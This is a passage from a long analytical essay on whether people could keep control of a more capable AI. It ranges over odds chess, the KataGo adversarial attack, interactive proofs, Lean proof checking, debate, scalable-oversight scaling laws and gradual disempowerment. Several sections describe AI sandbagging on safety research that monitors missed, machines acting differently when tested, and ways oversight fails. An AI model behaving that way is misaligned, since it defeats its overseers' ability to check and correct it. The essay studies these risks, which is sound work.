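Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these programs on his home computers, estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2,400 would need an extra rook to play them evenly, and one rated about 2,600 would need an extra knight. If Leela at its best is about as strong as Stockfish 14, a rook makes up for a rating gap of about 1,150 points and a knight for about 950. These figures are rough because people and programs mostly get their ratings from separate competitions.

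Material is also worth less to weaker players. Kaufman, rated about 2,400, found that he could play without one of his knights against students rated 1,800 and have an even game, so the knight was worth 600 points at that level. He guessed that it was worth only about 50 points between average eight-year-olds, because they give away pieces all the time. The amateur who beat Stockfish had often lost to their father as a child despite starting with an extra queen. Likewise, if a machine's makers had far more money and equipment than it did, they would still need to know how to use those resources.

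Kaufman (2025) explains in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that searching more deeply makes Leela play worse when it gives odds. With a deeper search, it calculates that every move loses and picks the one that would last longest against another program. With a shallower search, it will try a move that a strong program would refute but a person probably won't. Kaufman's team therefore limits Leela to examining about 800 positions a move when it starts without its queen, compared with 20,000 or more when it gives up a knight.

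So winning from a bad position depends partly on skill at exploiting human mistakes. A machine superb at mathematics but poor at predicting people might be like Stockfish without its queen. But developers can quickly train this skill too. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara, given an extra knight, beat an early version of Leela 7–3 in fast games. Ten months later, an extra knight was no longer enough for Caruana, who managed one draw in nine games.

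Odds chess, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, shows that superior skill doesn't always win. The advantage the weaker player needs depends on the time available and on how well the stronger player has prepared for an unequal game. But we can't infer from chess what would correspond to a queen in a real conflict. Chess has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and neither can invent a new piece or persuade an opposing one to change sides. The amateur concedes that secrecy, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict, but points out that a machine caught early might face all the world's armies while relying on people for its electricity.

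### One player against a crowd

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, began a game against anyone with an internet connection. Microsoft (1999), which hosted it, counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries. They had 24 hours to vote on each move, and four experts aged 14 to 19 gave them public advice. After four months and 62 moves, 51% of them voted to resign.

In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky treats Kasparov's win over thousands of people as evidence that people combine their thinking badly. He argues that defeating a thousand people evidently doesn't take a thousand times as much processing power as one person has. He thinks the problem is that speech carries too little information between brains.

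Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, draws almost the opposite lesson. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move, and on one turn 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves. Yet Kasparov, who could read much of the crowd's discussion as it planned its moves, said he often couldn't tell who was winning and that the game had taken more out of him than any other in his career. Nielsen credits one of the experts, the fifteen-year-old US women's champion Irina Krush. She collected the best ideas from the public forum and from grandmasters, and published them as a tree of possible moves and replies. From move 10 to move 50, the crowd always played what she recommended.

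Both accounts fit the result, because they compare the crowd with different players. The crowd played far better than its average member but lost to Kasparov, who was better than any of its members. One reader of Nielsen's essay estimated that Kasparov was 300 to 400 rating points above Krush, which would give her an average score of only 0.09 to 0.15 per game against him in ordinary play. The crowd probably did better than that, but a single game can't settle it, since a team exactly as strong as Kasparov would also have lost some games. The same reader thought that Krush and a few grandmasters had done nearly all the useful work, and that slow play had reduced Kasparov's usual advantages. Kasparov also had strong advisers and chess programs of his own.

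Voting hurt the crowd's play near the end. At move 51, voters narrowly rejected Krush's recommendation, which she believed would have led to a draw. Someone claimed to have voted many times for the other move, though the organisers denied that this was possible. Two moves later, nearly 5% of the votes went to a move that gave away the queen, and a participant explained that he had cast them to prove that repeat voting was possible.

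The crowd did better in a second game. In 2025, Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, drew with a team of 143,000 that chose each move by vote and had five coaches, as TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. The pieces started in a shuffled order, so neither side could rely on memorised openings. The team cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves, or about 16,000 a move, so only about one participant in nine voted on a typical move. On move five, a blunder that would have lost a piece came within 700 votes of being chosen. Chess.com, the host, had expected Carlsen to win easily, according to LatestLY's *Chess Grandmaster Magnus Carlsen Is Forced Into a Draw* (2025).

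The draw is some evidence that crowds can match the best individual, but the team may have had help from computers. By 2025 anyone could run a chess program much stronger than Carlsen on a phone, and the team would have benefited if even a few influential members had done so. Crowds have also lost such games. In *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*, Paul notes that the former champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024.

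These games probably understate the advantage of having more people. Everyone in the crowd worked on the same problem, the next move, and after the first few good analysts, each extra person added very little. Large organisations gain far more from extra people because they divide the work. A thousand engineers can design a thousand parts of an aeroplane, which no single engineer could do in a lifetime. However, if a machine could read the messages of people defending themselves against it, they would share the crowd's worst handicap, which was planning in front of their opponent.

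### A blind spot in Go

Weaker players can sometimes win with no material advantage. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games when KataGo was playing at a superhuman level, although human amateurs could beat their program.

In this attack, the player lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. A person who understands the trick can use it without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, won 14 of 15 games this way.

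A single scale such as Elo can't rank these players correctly, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human professional, and an amateur beats the attacker. A machine that is far better than people on average may therefore still have a weakness that people can exploit.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence, along with repeated training against new attackers and a different type of neural network. The defences helped against attacks the programs had already met. But each time the researchers trained a new attacker, it learned to win most of its games, usually with another version of the ring.

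The attackers found this weakness without being better at Go than the program, by practising against a fixed copy of it as often as they liked. This is encouraging for the makers of AI systems, who can do the same. But in Go, an attacker can see clearly when it has won. Rehearsing is harder against a machine that might behave differently when it detects a test, and one that keeps learning might detect the trick after losing once. People have blind spots too, and a machine that talks to millions of people has plenty of opportunities to find them.

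### Ability and high office

Unlike chess players, who start with their pieces, people have to acquire money and authority, and more able people may be better at doing so. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer compared the army test results of about 1.3 million Swedish men with their later careers. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, and in the top 5% on a measure that combined cognitive ability with height and a psychologist's assessment of personality.

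These results give a rough estimate of how much ability helps. If half of the chief executives came from the top 17% of men and half from the other 83%, a man in the first group was about five times as likely to reach the position (83/17 ≈ 4.9). On the combined measure, a man in the top 5% was 19 times as likely (95/5). Some of that advantage may come from family or schooling rather than ability.

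Ability helps a lot but is far from decisive. For every large-company chief executive, Adams and colleagues found over a hundred managers who had better traits than the median such executive but never got such a job. Most able managers were bound to miss out because there are very few of these jobs, but Barak and Edelman argued from similar Swedish figures that choosing by ability alone would have produced leaders much nearer the top of the ability range.

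The study fits the view that power rests largely on other people's trust and money. It is weaker evidence about machines, which might differ from people far more than people differ from one another and wouldn't be limited to one career. If boards began to trust a machine with decisions because it made good ones, it could also gain a great deal of authority without competing for the chief executive's job.

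### How well small groups combine

Anita Woolley and colleagues tested whether groups have a general factor like the one found in individual test scores. In a study published in *Science* in 2010, they gave 192 groups of two to five people tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for a little over 40% of the variance. They called this factor *collective intelligence*, though the term is also used more broadly for everything a group can achieve together.

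A group's score on this factor correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of its members or with that of its cleverest member. It correlated more strongly with how well members could read emotions from photographs of eyes and how evenly they took turns to speak. If that is right, a machine's makers could become considerably better at solving problems by organising themselves differently.

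Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) could not reproduce this. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and taking turns made no clear difference. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and doubted that the tasks had enough in common to justify a general factor. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others (2021) then combined 22 samples covering 1,356 groups and found such a factor. In their analysis, the way a group worked together predicted its score better than its members' individual skill did.

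Riedl and Woolley's analysis is much larger, but it comes partly from the researchers who proposed the idea. Members' ability and the group's organisation both seem to matter, and their relative importance seems to depend on the tasks.

In 2006, Patrick Laughlin and colleagues used a code-breaking puzzle to test whether a group does better than its best member would alone. Groups of three, four or five students needed fewer attempts than the best of the same number of students working alone, while pairs did only about as well as the better of two. The puzzle favours groups because people can easily recognise a correct idea when somebody suggests it. On problems where they can't, the best member may fail to convince the others.

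All these groups were small, and most worked together for no more than a few hours, so their results don't extend easily to a laboratory with thousands of staff. But they are evidence against treating a group's ability as the sum of its members' abilities. If the machine also works as a group of copies, its makers should ask how well the copies work together.

### People and other apes

Individual intelligence may not be the main reason Russell's gorillas lost control of their future to a more intelligent species. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On problems about space, quantity and cause, the children did about as well as the chimpanzees. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half that.

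The children were very young. Adults would have beaten the chimpanzees at everything, but adults have had many more years to learn from other people. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans are dominant because of this learning. Each generation inherits tools and methods that no individual could have invented, and improves a few of them.

One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who crossed Australia in 1861. On the way back they ran out of food at Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. They ate the same fern as the Yandruwandha but probably didn't know how to remove a substance in it that destroys vitamin B1. Both men died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

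Henrich also gives a simple model of how inventiveness compares with the chance to learn. Suppose that one person in ten among the Geniuses invents a useful tool unaided, but each has only one friend to learn from. Among the Butterflies, only one person in a thousand invents it, but each has ten friends. Anyone who fails to invent it has a 50% chance of learning it from each friend who has it. If *p* is the share of Geniuses who end up with the tool, then in the long run

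*p* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × *p*

which gives *p* = 0.1/0.55, or about 18%. The same reasoning for the Butterflies gives about 99.9%. The Geniuses are a hundred times as inventive, and most of them still have to manage without the tool.

The model assumes that everyone is equally good at learning from a friend. Chimpanzees also learn from one another, and some groups crack nuts with stones while others don't. But they have never built up anything like human technology, presumably because their brains are different. So individual ability is still part of the explanation for human dominance, alongside culture. A modest difference in what individuals could learn may have been enough to start a process that eventually produced an enormous difference in power.

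If human power comes mainly from accumulated knowledge, as Henrich argues, then a machine with only a better brain would lack what it needed, as Burke did at Cooper Creek. But today's language models start with much of what people have written down, and their developers can copy anything one model learns in training to every other copy. Such machines could be as inventive as the Geniuses and better connected than the Butterflies.

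Gorillas could not understand or borrow what people were building, but people can use what a machine discovers. Mathematicians, for example, improved on the model's construction for multiplying matrices. This keeps people from falling behind as other apes did, but only as long as they can follow the machine's work well enough to use it.

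## Can people check and correct a machine more able than they are?

Checking an answer often takes much less ability than finding it. To factor 8,051, a person can try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, until the twenty-third prime, 83, works. Someone given the answer, 83 × 97, can check it with one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. For a product of two 300-digit primes, trial division would take longer than the sun will last, but a computer can still check the answer in well under a second.

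Some answers are harder to check. A delivery firm can confirm that a route visits every customer and is 412 kilometres long, but it can't tell from the route alone whether a shorter one exists. A more able machine could therefore give people a correct answer that they can't confirm by inspecting it, though they can sometimes confirm it by asking the machine questions.

### Questions that expose a bluffer

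Suppose that two balls look the same to a colour-blind examiner, and a helper tells her that one is red and the other green. She holds one in each hand, puts her hands behind her back, and decides at random whether to swap the balls. Then she shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he always knows. If they are the same, he can only guess, and his chance of surviving ten rounds is

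(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024

A bluffer's chance of passing all twenty rounds is about one in a million. Even the cleverest machine imaginable could do no better than guess if it were bluffing. The examiner doesn't have to trust the helper, follow an argument or see the colours. But she must keep her choices secret, because a bluffer who could see them in a mirror behind her would pass every time.

Computer scientists call such an exchange an *interactive proof*. The checker has limited time but can make random choices, while the prover may have unlimited ability and may lie. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that such exchanges can settle exactly those yes-or-no questions that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. "Reasonable" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The theorem,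 known as IP = PSPACE, covers questions such as whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, even on a board so large that nobody could search all the continuations.

The method turns the question into arithmetic and tests the prover at random points. Take the formula *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*y* + 3*xy*, and add up its values for the four ways of setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1. They are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the total is 9. The checker can catch a prover who claims that it is 10:

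1. She asks him to add up over *y* only and send her the result as a formula in *x*. The true formula is 5*x* + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. His must add up to 10, so he sends a false one, such as 6*x* + 2.
2. She picks a random number, say *x* = 7. His formula gives 44 and the true one gives 37, so he now has to defend the claim that *g*(7, 0) + *g*(7, 1) = 44.
3. He has to send another false formula, this time for *g*(7, *y*). She picks a random *y*, works out *g*(7, *y*) herself and finds that his formula is almost certainly wrong there.

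Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if she picks at random from a million numbers, each false formula has at most a one-in-a-million chance of matching the true one at the number she picks. With 100 variables, the sum would have 2^100 terms, far too many to add up. But the exchange would take only 100 rounds, and the chance of a lie going undetected would be at most 1 in 10,000.

The theorem applies only to questions with a complete and exact definition, such as whether the first player in a game can force a win, and not to questions like whether a law would make people better off. An honest prover may also need far more computing power than any real machine has.

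### How people checked the proofs of 2026

Mathematicians checked many of the AI proofs of autumn 2026 with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. No researcher can personally verify everything they rely on, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the "trust bottleneck". With Lean, researchers need to trust only a small program called the kernel. Lean's creator, de Moura, notes in *Lean* (2026) that other programs can check the exported proofs independently.

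Wiener's warning that machines work faster than people can understand them also applies to proofs. People could hardly have kept up by reading the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. First Proof Project's *Third Batch* (2026) describes a more traditional review in the same month. About 30 expert referees had a week to grade five AI systems' solutions to ten unpublished problems, each of which had a human proof of at most 12 pages. At that rate of 50 solutions a week, the referees would have needed more than 14 weeks for OpenAI's manuscripts, even if the manuscripts were no longer than the solutions.

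About 45% of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that about half were unverified at release. A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. A sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). We can't infer from three withdrawals how many errors remain in the other unchecked manuscripts, but Lean would have rejected a proof with a wrong sign at a crucial step.

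The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a harder test, because nobody had read it. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026) recounts that Alpöge posted its 17 million lines of Lean with only a four-page note. Volunteers then rebuilt the code on their own computers, and several independently written checkers accepted it. Within about a day, the organisations behind Lean and its main library had certified the proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. This is useful because, as Buzzard mentions, Lean has had a bug that let it accept a false proof.

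Human referees had struggled with much smaller proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. The proof consisted of about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain that it was right. Hales organised a project to formalise the proof, and the project finished in 2014.

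A computer check can also help an author find his own mistake. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, thought he had proved that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer doubted the proof and suggested that he try Lean, a proof checker. He had never used it, so AI agents, which were much better at writing Lean than he was, wrote most of the code. To formalise the last step, he had to write down a claim that his manuscript had passed over, and he saw that he had never proved it.

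### Is it the right theorem?

A checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement in the code. People still have to judge whether that statement says what they meant. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. For all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3,

*a^n* + *b^n* ≠ *c^n*

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally adds a condition that no numbers meet, the statement becomes trivially true, and Lean will accept a very short proof of it.

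For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One of these papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

Even reading a theorem's statement can be a large job. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that sorts the basic building blocks of symmetry into families. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them.

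Physicists met the same problem with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. A committee of five experts reviewed it. In their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid. They found it harder to judge whether the theorem proved was the one announced. At first the theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. On 3 November Douglas and colleagues had hoped to finish checking the definitions very soon, but the work took longer than they had expected.

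The committee could judge a proof that none of its members had found because they already knew what a Yang–Mills theory should be. The Riemann hypothesis was easier still, since Lean's library had contained a definition of it for years. But people don't always agree on whether a formal statement matches the informal one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* mentions such a dispute over another OpenAI result, on the equations of fluid flow. If a machine developed a new field with its own concepts, people would have to learn those concepts before they could say whether it had proved anything they wanted to know.

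### Marking work without a proof checker

Most work has no formal statement, so people mark it against their own answers. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026), the physicist Suvrat Raju describes collecting 50 problems that his colleagues had solved but never published. Each takes a leading physicist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to get nearly 90% of them right. When Raju's team showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it pointed out errors in several of those solutions. Its corrected score was 49 out of 50.

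This is mostly good news for checking, because the physicists could recognise the errors once they knew where to look. Andreas Karch, the physicist who wrote one of the wrong answers, now has the model check one of his old papers each day. But before the mark scheme was corrected, the better the model was, the more often it would have lost marks for correct answers. Training a model on those marks would have taught it to repeat the physicists' mistakes.

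In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied how much that matters. People couldn't yet supervise a machine far more able than themselves, so the researchers let a small model play the part of the person. They trained a model of about GPT-2's ability on a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. They also trained GPT-4 on the correct labels to see how well it could have done. Their measure was the share of the gap that the student recovered:

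(student − teacher) / (best possible − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% right, GPT-4 trained on the teacher's labels gets 75%, and GPT-4 trained on correct labels gets 90%, the share of the gap recovered is 15/30, or half.

On language tasks with the weakest teacher, ordinary training recovered about a quarter of the gap. The share rose to nearly 80% when the training also rewarded GPT-4 for keeping confident answers that the teacher disagreed with. Results were worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, training with a very weak teacher recovered almost none of the gap, and ordinary training recovered only about a tenth when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

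The student can beat its teacher because it already knows much of what it needs, and the teacher's labels mainly show it which task to do. It also has trouble learning mistakes that follow no pattern, but people's mistakes often do follow one. If people tend to approve of well-written falsehoods, a capable student can learn to write them. The most successful version of the training worked by letting the student overrule its teacher. That helps when the student is right about a language task, but makers who want to correct a machine's goals need it to defer to them.

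### Debate between machines

Another proposal is to have one machine expose another's mistakes. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to defend every step of a false argument while the opponent has to disprove only one. In theory, if both debaters argue perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle the same class of questions as in Shamir's theorem.

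The first experiment in "AI safety via debate" used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. When two debaters who could see the whole picture took turns revealing the pixels, each arguing for a different digit, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%.

Later experiments used questions about short stories that the judge hadn't read. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate each other. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single adviser who might be lying. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, which could quote from the story. Human judges chose correctly between two answers 88% of the time, up from 60% without a debate. When weaker models acted as judges,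 their accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate.

These debaters knew more than the judge mainly because they could see the story. A quotation from it can settle a dispute, and anyone can understand one. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) also tried subjects such as mathematics and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was a weaker model. Debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, and results on the other tasks were mixed. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the study as finding that oversight works in some conditions and fails when the gap in ability becomes too large.

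Debate has a further weakness, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. Suppose a dishonest debater gives an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the honest debater can't tell which. A judge with time to examine one step at random will miss the mistake 999 times out of 1,000. In Shamir's method, by contrast, one random test is usually enough, because a false formula gives the wrong value at almost every point. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a form of debate designed to overcome this weakness. They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much effort as a dishonest one, provided the answer isn't too sensitive to small errors in the debaters' estimates. Researchers have to find out case by case whether real questions meet that condition.

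### As the gap widens

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tries to measure how quickly oversight deteriorates. It treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and gives each player an Elo rating, as in chess. Language models of different strengths played four such games. The paper uses the results to estimate how a model's rating in each game depends on its general ability.

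The relationship between general ability and skill at the game is flat at both ends. Below some level of ability, a model plays very badly, and a little more ability doesn't help. Above another level, it plays about as well as possible. Two players above that level are evenly matched, even if one is much more intelligent in general. So people could keep up with a superintelligence at some tasks, just as a careful child can always draw at noughts and crosses. It would be very useful to know which oversight tasks are like this.

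The paper also considers a chain, in which people oversee a slightly stronger model, then use that model to oversee a stronger one, and so on. A chain has smaller gaps but more places to fail. Suppose that the task favours the overseer as much as a 400-point lead would, perhaps because checking is easier than finding. By the Elo formula, an overseer then has a 50% chance against a system 400 points stronger. If a model halfway between them takes over the second stage, each stage succeeds with a probability of about 76%, and the chance of both succeeding is

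0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 0.58

With four stages, the success rate falls back to 52%. If the task doesn't favour the overseer at all, adding a second stage lowers the success rate from 9% to 6%.

For a general gap of 400 points, the paper estimates these rates of success for chains:

| Game | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer | 13.5% |
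| Backdoor Code, about finding a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames, a simulated conflict | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the stronger system is even more capable. The last two rates are close to the 9% that a chess player would score against an opponent rated 400 points higher, so the overseer in those games gained almost nothing from being the one who checks.

The figures suggest that oversight is hardest in tasks where the stronger side can hide something, and those tasks matter most if a machine's aims differ from its makers'. But the figures depend on the rules of each game, which may favour one side, and on models standing in for people, so they aren't forecasts of whether people will keep control of a real machine.

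People overseeing a machine also have to decide when to check it. *The Oversight Game* models a machine that chooses whether to act or ask, and a person who chooses whether to trust it or check it. It proves that under certain conditions the two can learn to keep checks to a minimum without giving up safety. The proof assumes a particular relation between the machine's interests and the person's, so it doesn't cover a machine that benefits from the person's mistakes.

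### Reading the machine instead of its answers

All these methods involve judging a machine by what it produces, and a machine that does poor work on purpose may disguise it as an honest effort. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its monitors had mostly missed deliberately poor work by one of its models.

Makers have an advantage that employers lack, because they can record everything that happens inside a network as it works. The record for each word is an enormous list of numbers, and *interpretability* is the attempt to work out what they mean. If researchers could tell from the numbers that a model believed its own report was false, it wouldn't matter how convincing the report was.

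In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that a complete account of how a model works has proved difficult, and that the team has moved from that aim to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them. But Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

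Even a fairly accurate monitor would leave people with a lot to do. Suppose a model deceives its users in 100 out of a million answers, and a monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the honest answers. It will flag 90 deceptive answers and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be right. Someone still has to investigate each flag, which again means judging the machine's work. The translation of the model's internal activity may also be wrong. Researchers can test it by changing that activity and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the translation predicts, but only for behaviour they know how to recognise.

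### No test for every program

Some writers argue that computer science rules out a reliable check. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, base their argument on the halting problem, which Turing proved that no procedure can solve for every program. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a procedure could tell, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people.
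2. Take any program *T* that is harmless in itself, and write a new program that first runs *T* and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if *T* stops, since otherwise it never gets to the harmful part.
4. So the procedure would also tell us whether *T* stops, for every *T*.
5. No procedure can do that, so no procedure can identify every harmful program.

The proof is correct, and a theorem by Henry Rice extends it to almost any question about what programs do. Alfonseca and colleagues note that no general test is possible for whether a program is superintelligent.

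But the makers of a machine need to judge only the program they want to run, and they can choose one that is easy to judge. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concludes that people can't fully control advanced AI, yet he accepts that they can verify a noughts-and-crosses program completely. Makers can also use a cautious test that approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety. Turing's theorem doesn't rule out such a test, which will reject some harmless programs. Makers could also guarantee that a program halts by adding a timer that stops it after an hour, but the program could still do harm before then.

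An example in the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues now counts against their argument. A *busy beaver* is the program that writes the most marks before it stops, among all programs of a given size for a very simple kind of computer. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016 nobody knew the answer even for programs with five states, because nobody had managed to prove that about 40 of them run for ever. In 2024 an online group made up largely of amateurs settled all of these cases, and a proof checker confirmed the result. The group didn't need a general method, because it could use different arguments for different programs.

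Yampolskiy quotes a similar reply from Yudkowsky, who argues that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone could ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky's own pessimism is a judgement about people and deadlines and is not based on any theorem about computation.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this answer. They agree that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. But they think a superintelligence would be too general for such methods, because it would take in the state of the whole world and have to solve problems like epidemics and climate change. This is a better objection than the theorem. A trained network has billions of parameters that no one chose individually, and nobody has proved that a leading model will not harm people, or anything close to that.

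Nobody has written that statement down precisely either. The paper simply assumes that a program either harms people or doesn't, while the Yang–Mills committee needed weeks to settle what a theorem in its own subject should say. Narrower statements are easier to define and prove. The drug company could define what it means for its protein machine to stay within budget and prove that the payment program never approves an order above the limit, whatever order the machine submits. It couldn't prove in the same way that every protein within the budget is safe.

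## Would people act together, and would machines?

Checking a machine's work takes time, and people will do it only if they can wait for the results. A drug company that tests every protein for a month may lose customers to a rival that lets its machine decide what to make. Together, the two companies have the staff, money and switches to stay in charge of their machines, but each may give up some control to keep pace with the other.

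### How rivalry leads to delegation

Suppose that two companies compete for a market worth 100. Each can leave its important decisions to people or hand them to an AI system that decides faster. If both do the same, they split the market equally, and if only one hands over, it gets 80. But each handover also adds to the risk of a disaster, at an average cost of 20 to both companies. The payoffs, with company A's first, are:

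| | B keeps people in charge | B hands over |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **A hands over** | 60, 0 | 10, 10 |

A ends up 10 better off by handing over, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both hand over and get 10 each instead of 50, although neither has miscalculated and no machine has tried to gain power.

The result would change if a handover cost each company 35 instead of 20, because each would then do better to keep people in charge whatever the other did. Companies that take the danger seriously are therefore less likely to fall into this trap, unless most of the harm would fall on outsiders. With the original figures, the companies could agree to keep people in charge, but each would gain 10 by secretly breaking the agreement. If inspectors caught one breach in four, the fine would have to exceed 40 to deter the companies.

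*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* predicts this trap at every level of society, because those who cede more control to AI systems win at the expense of those who cede less. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes an opposing force in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the example, keeping people in charge would only need to bring each company extra recruits and customers worth slightly more than 10. But Amodei's evidence comes from his own company's hiring, and he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

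### Losing influence without a takeover

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any machine seizing it. They called this *gradual disempowerment*. In outline, the argument is:

1. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, money and ideas.
2. AI systems come to do the work better and more cheaply, and competition pushes institutions to use them.
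3. The institutions then need people less and have less reason to serve them.
4. Losing influence in one area weakens people in the others. For instance, people without wages have less money to spend on politics.
5. In the end people have too little influence left to reverse the change.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would soon ruin it. If taxes on AI companies later supply 90% of its revenue, the same strike would cost it at most 10%. People may still have the vote, but they would have lost one way to make the government respect it.

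One economic reply is that people could live on shares in AI companies or on taxes the state collects from those companies. This income would replace their wages, but they would still depend on courts and legislatures to protect their claims to it, and the companies might have much better lawyers and lobbyists. Another reply is that people could ask loyal AI advisers where a policy would lead and oppose it in time. Defenders of the argument answer that many AI systems will work for companies and states, whose interests already differ from those of most people.

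*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that such outcomes are a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. It also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge. Slow change gives people time, but they would have to use their influence before they lost too much of it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out resistance. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and people who expect to lose control to AI may organise to prevent it long before it happens. Jedlička therefore expects serious conflict and sudden changes of direction rather than the steady drift that Kulveit and colleagues expect.

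He is probably right that people will resist, but resistance can fail. In the example of the two companies, the one that kept people in charge ended up with nothing when its rival handed control to machines. Conflict might even speed up delegation if governments that feared each other gave their weapons more autonomy.

### Attempts to slow down in late 2026

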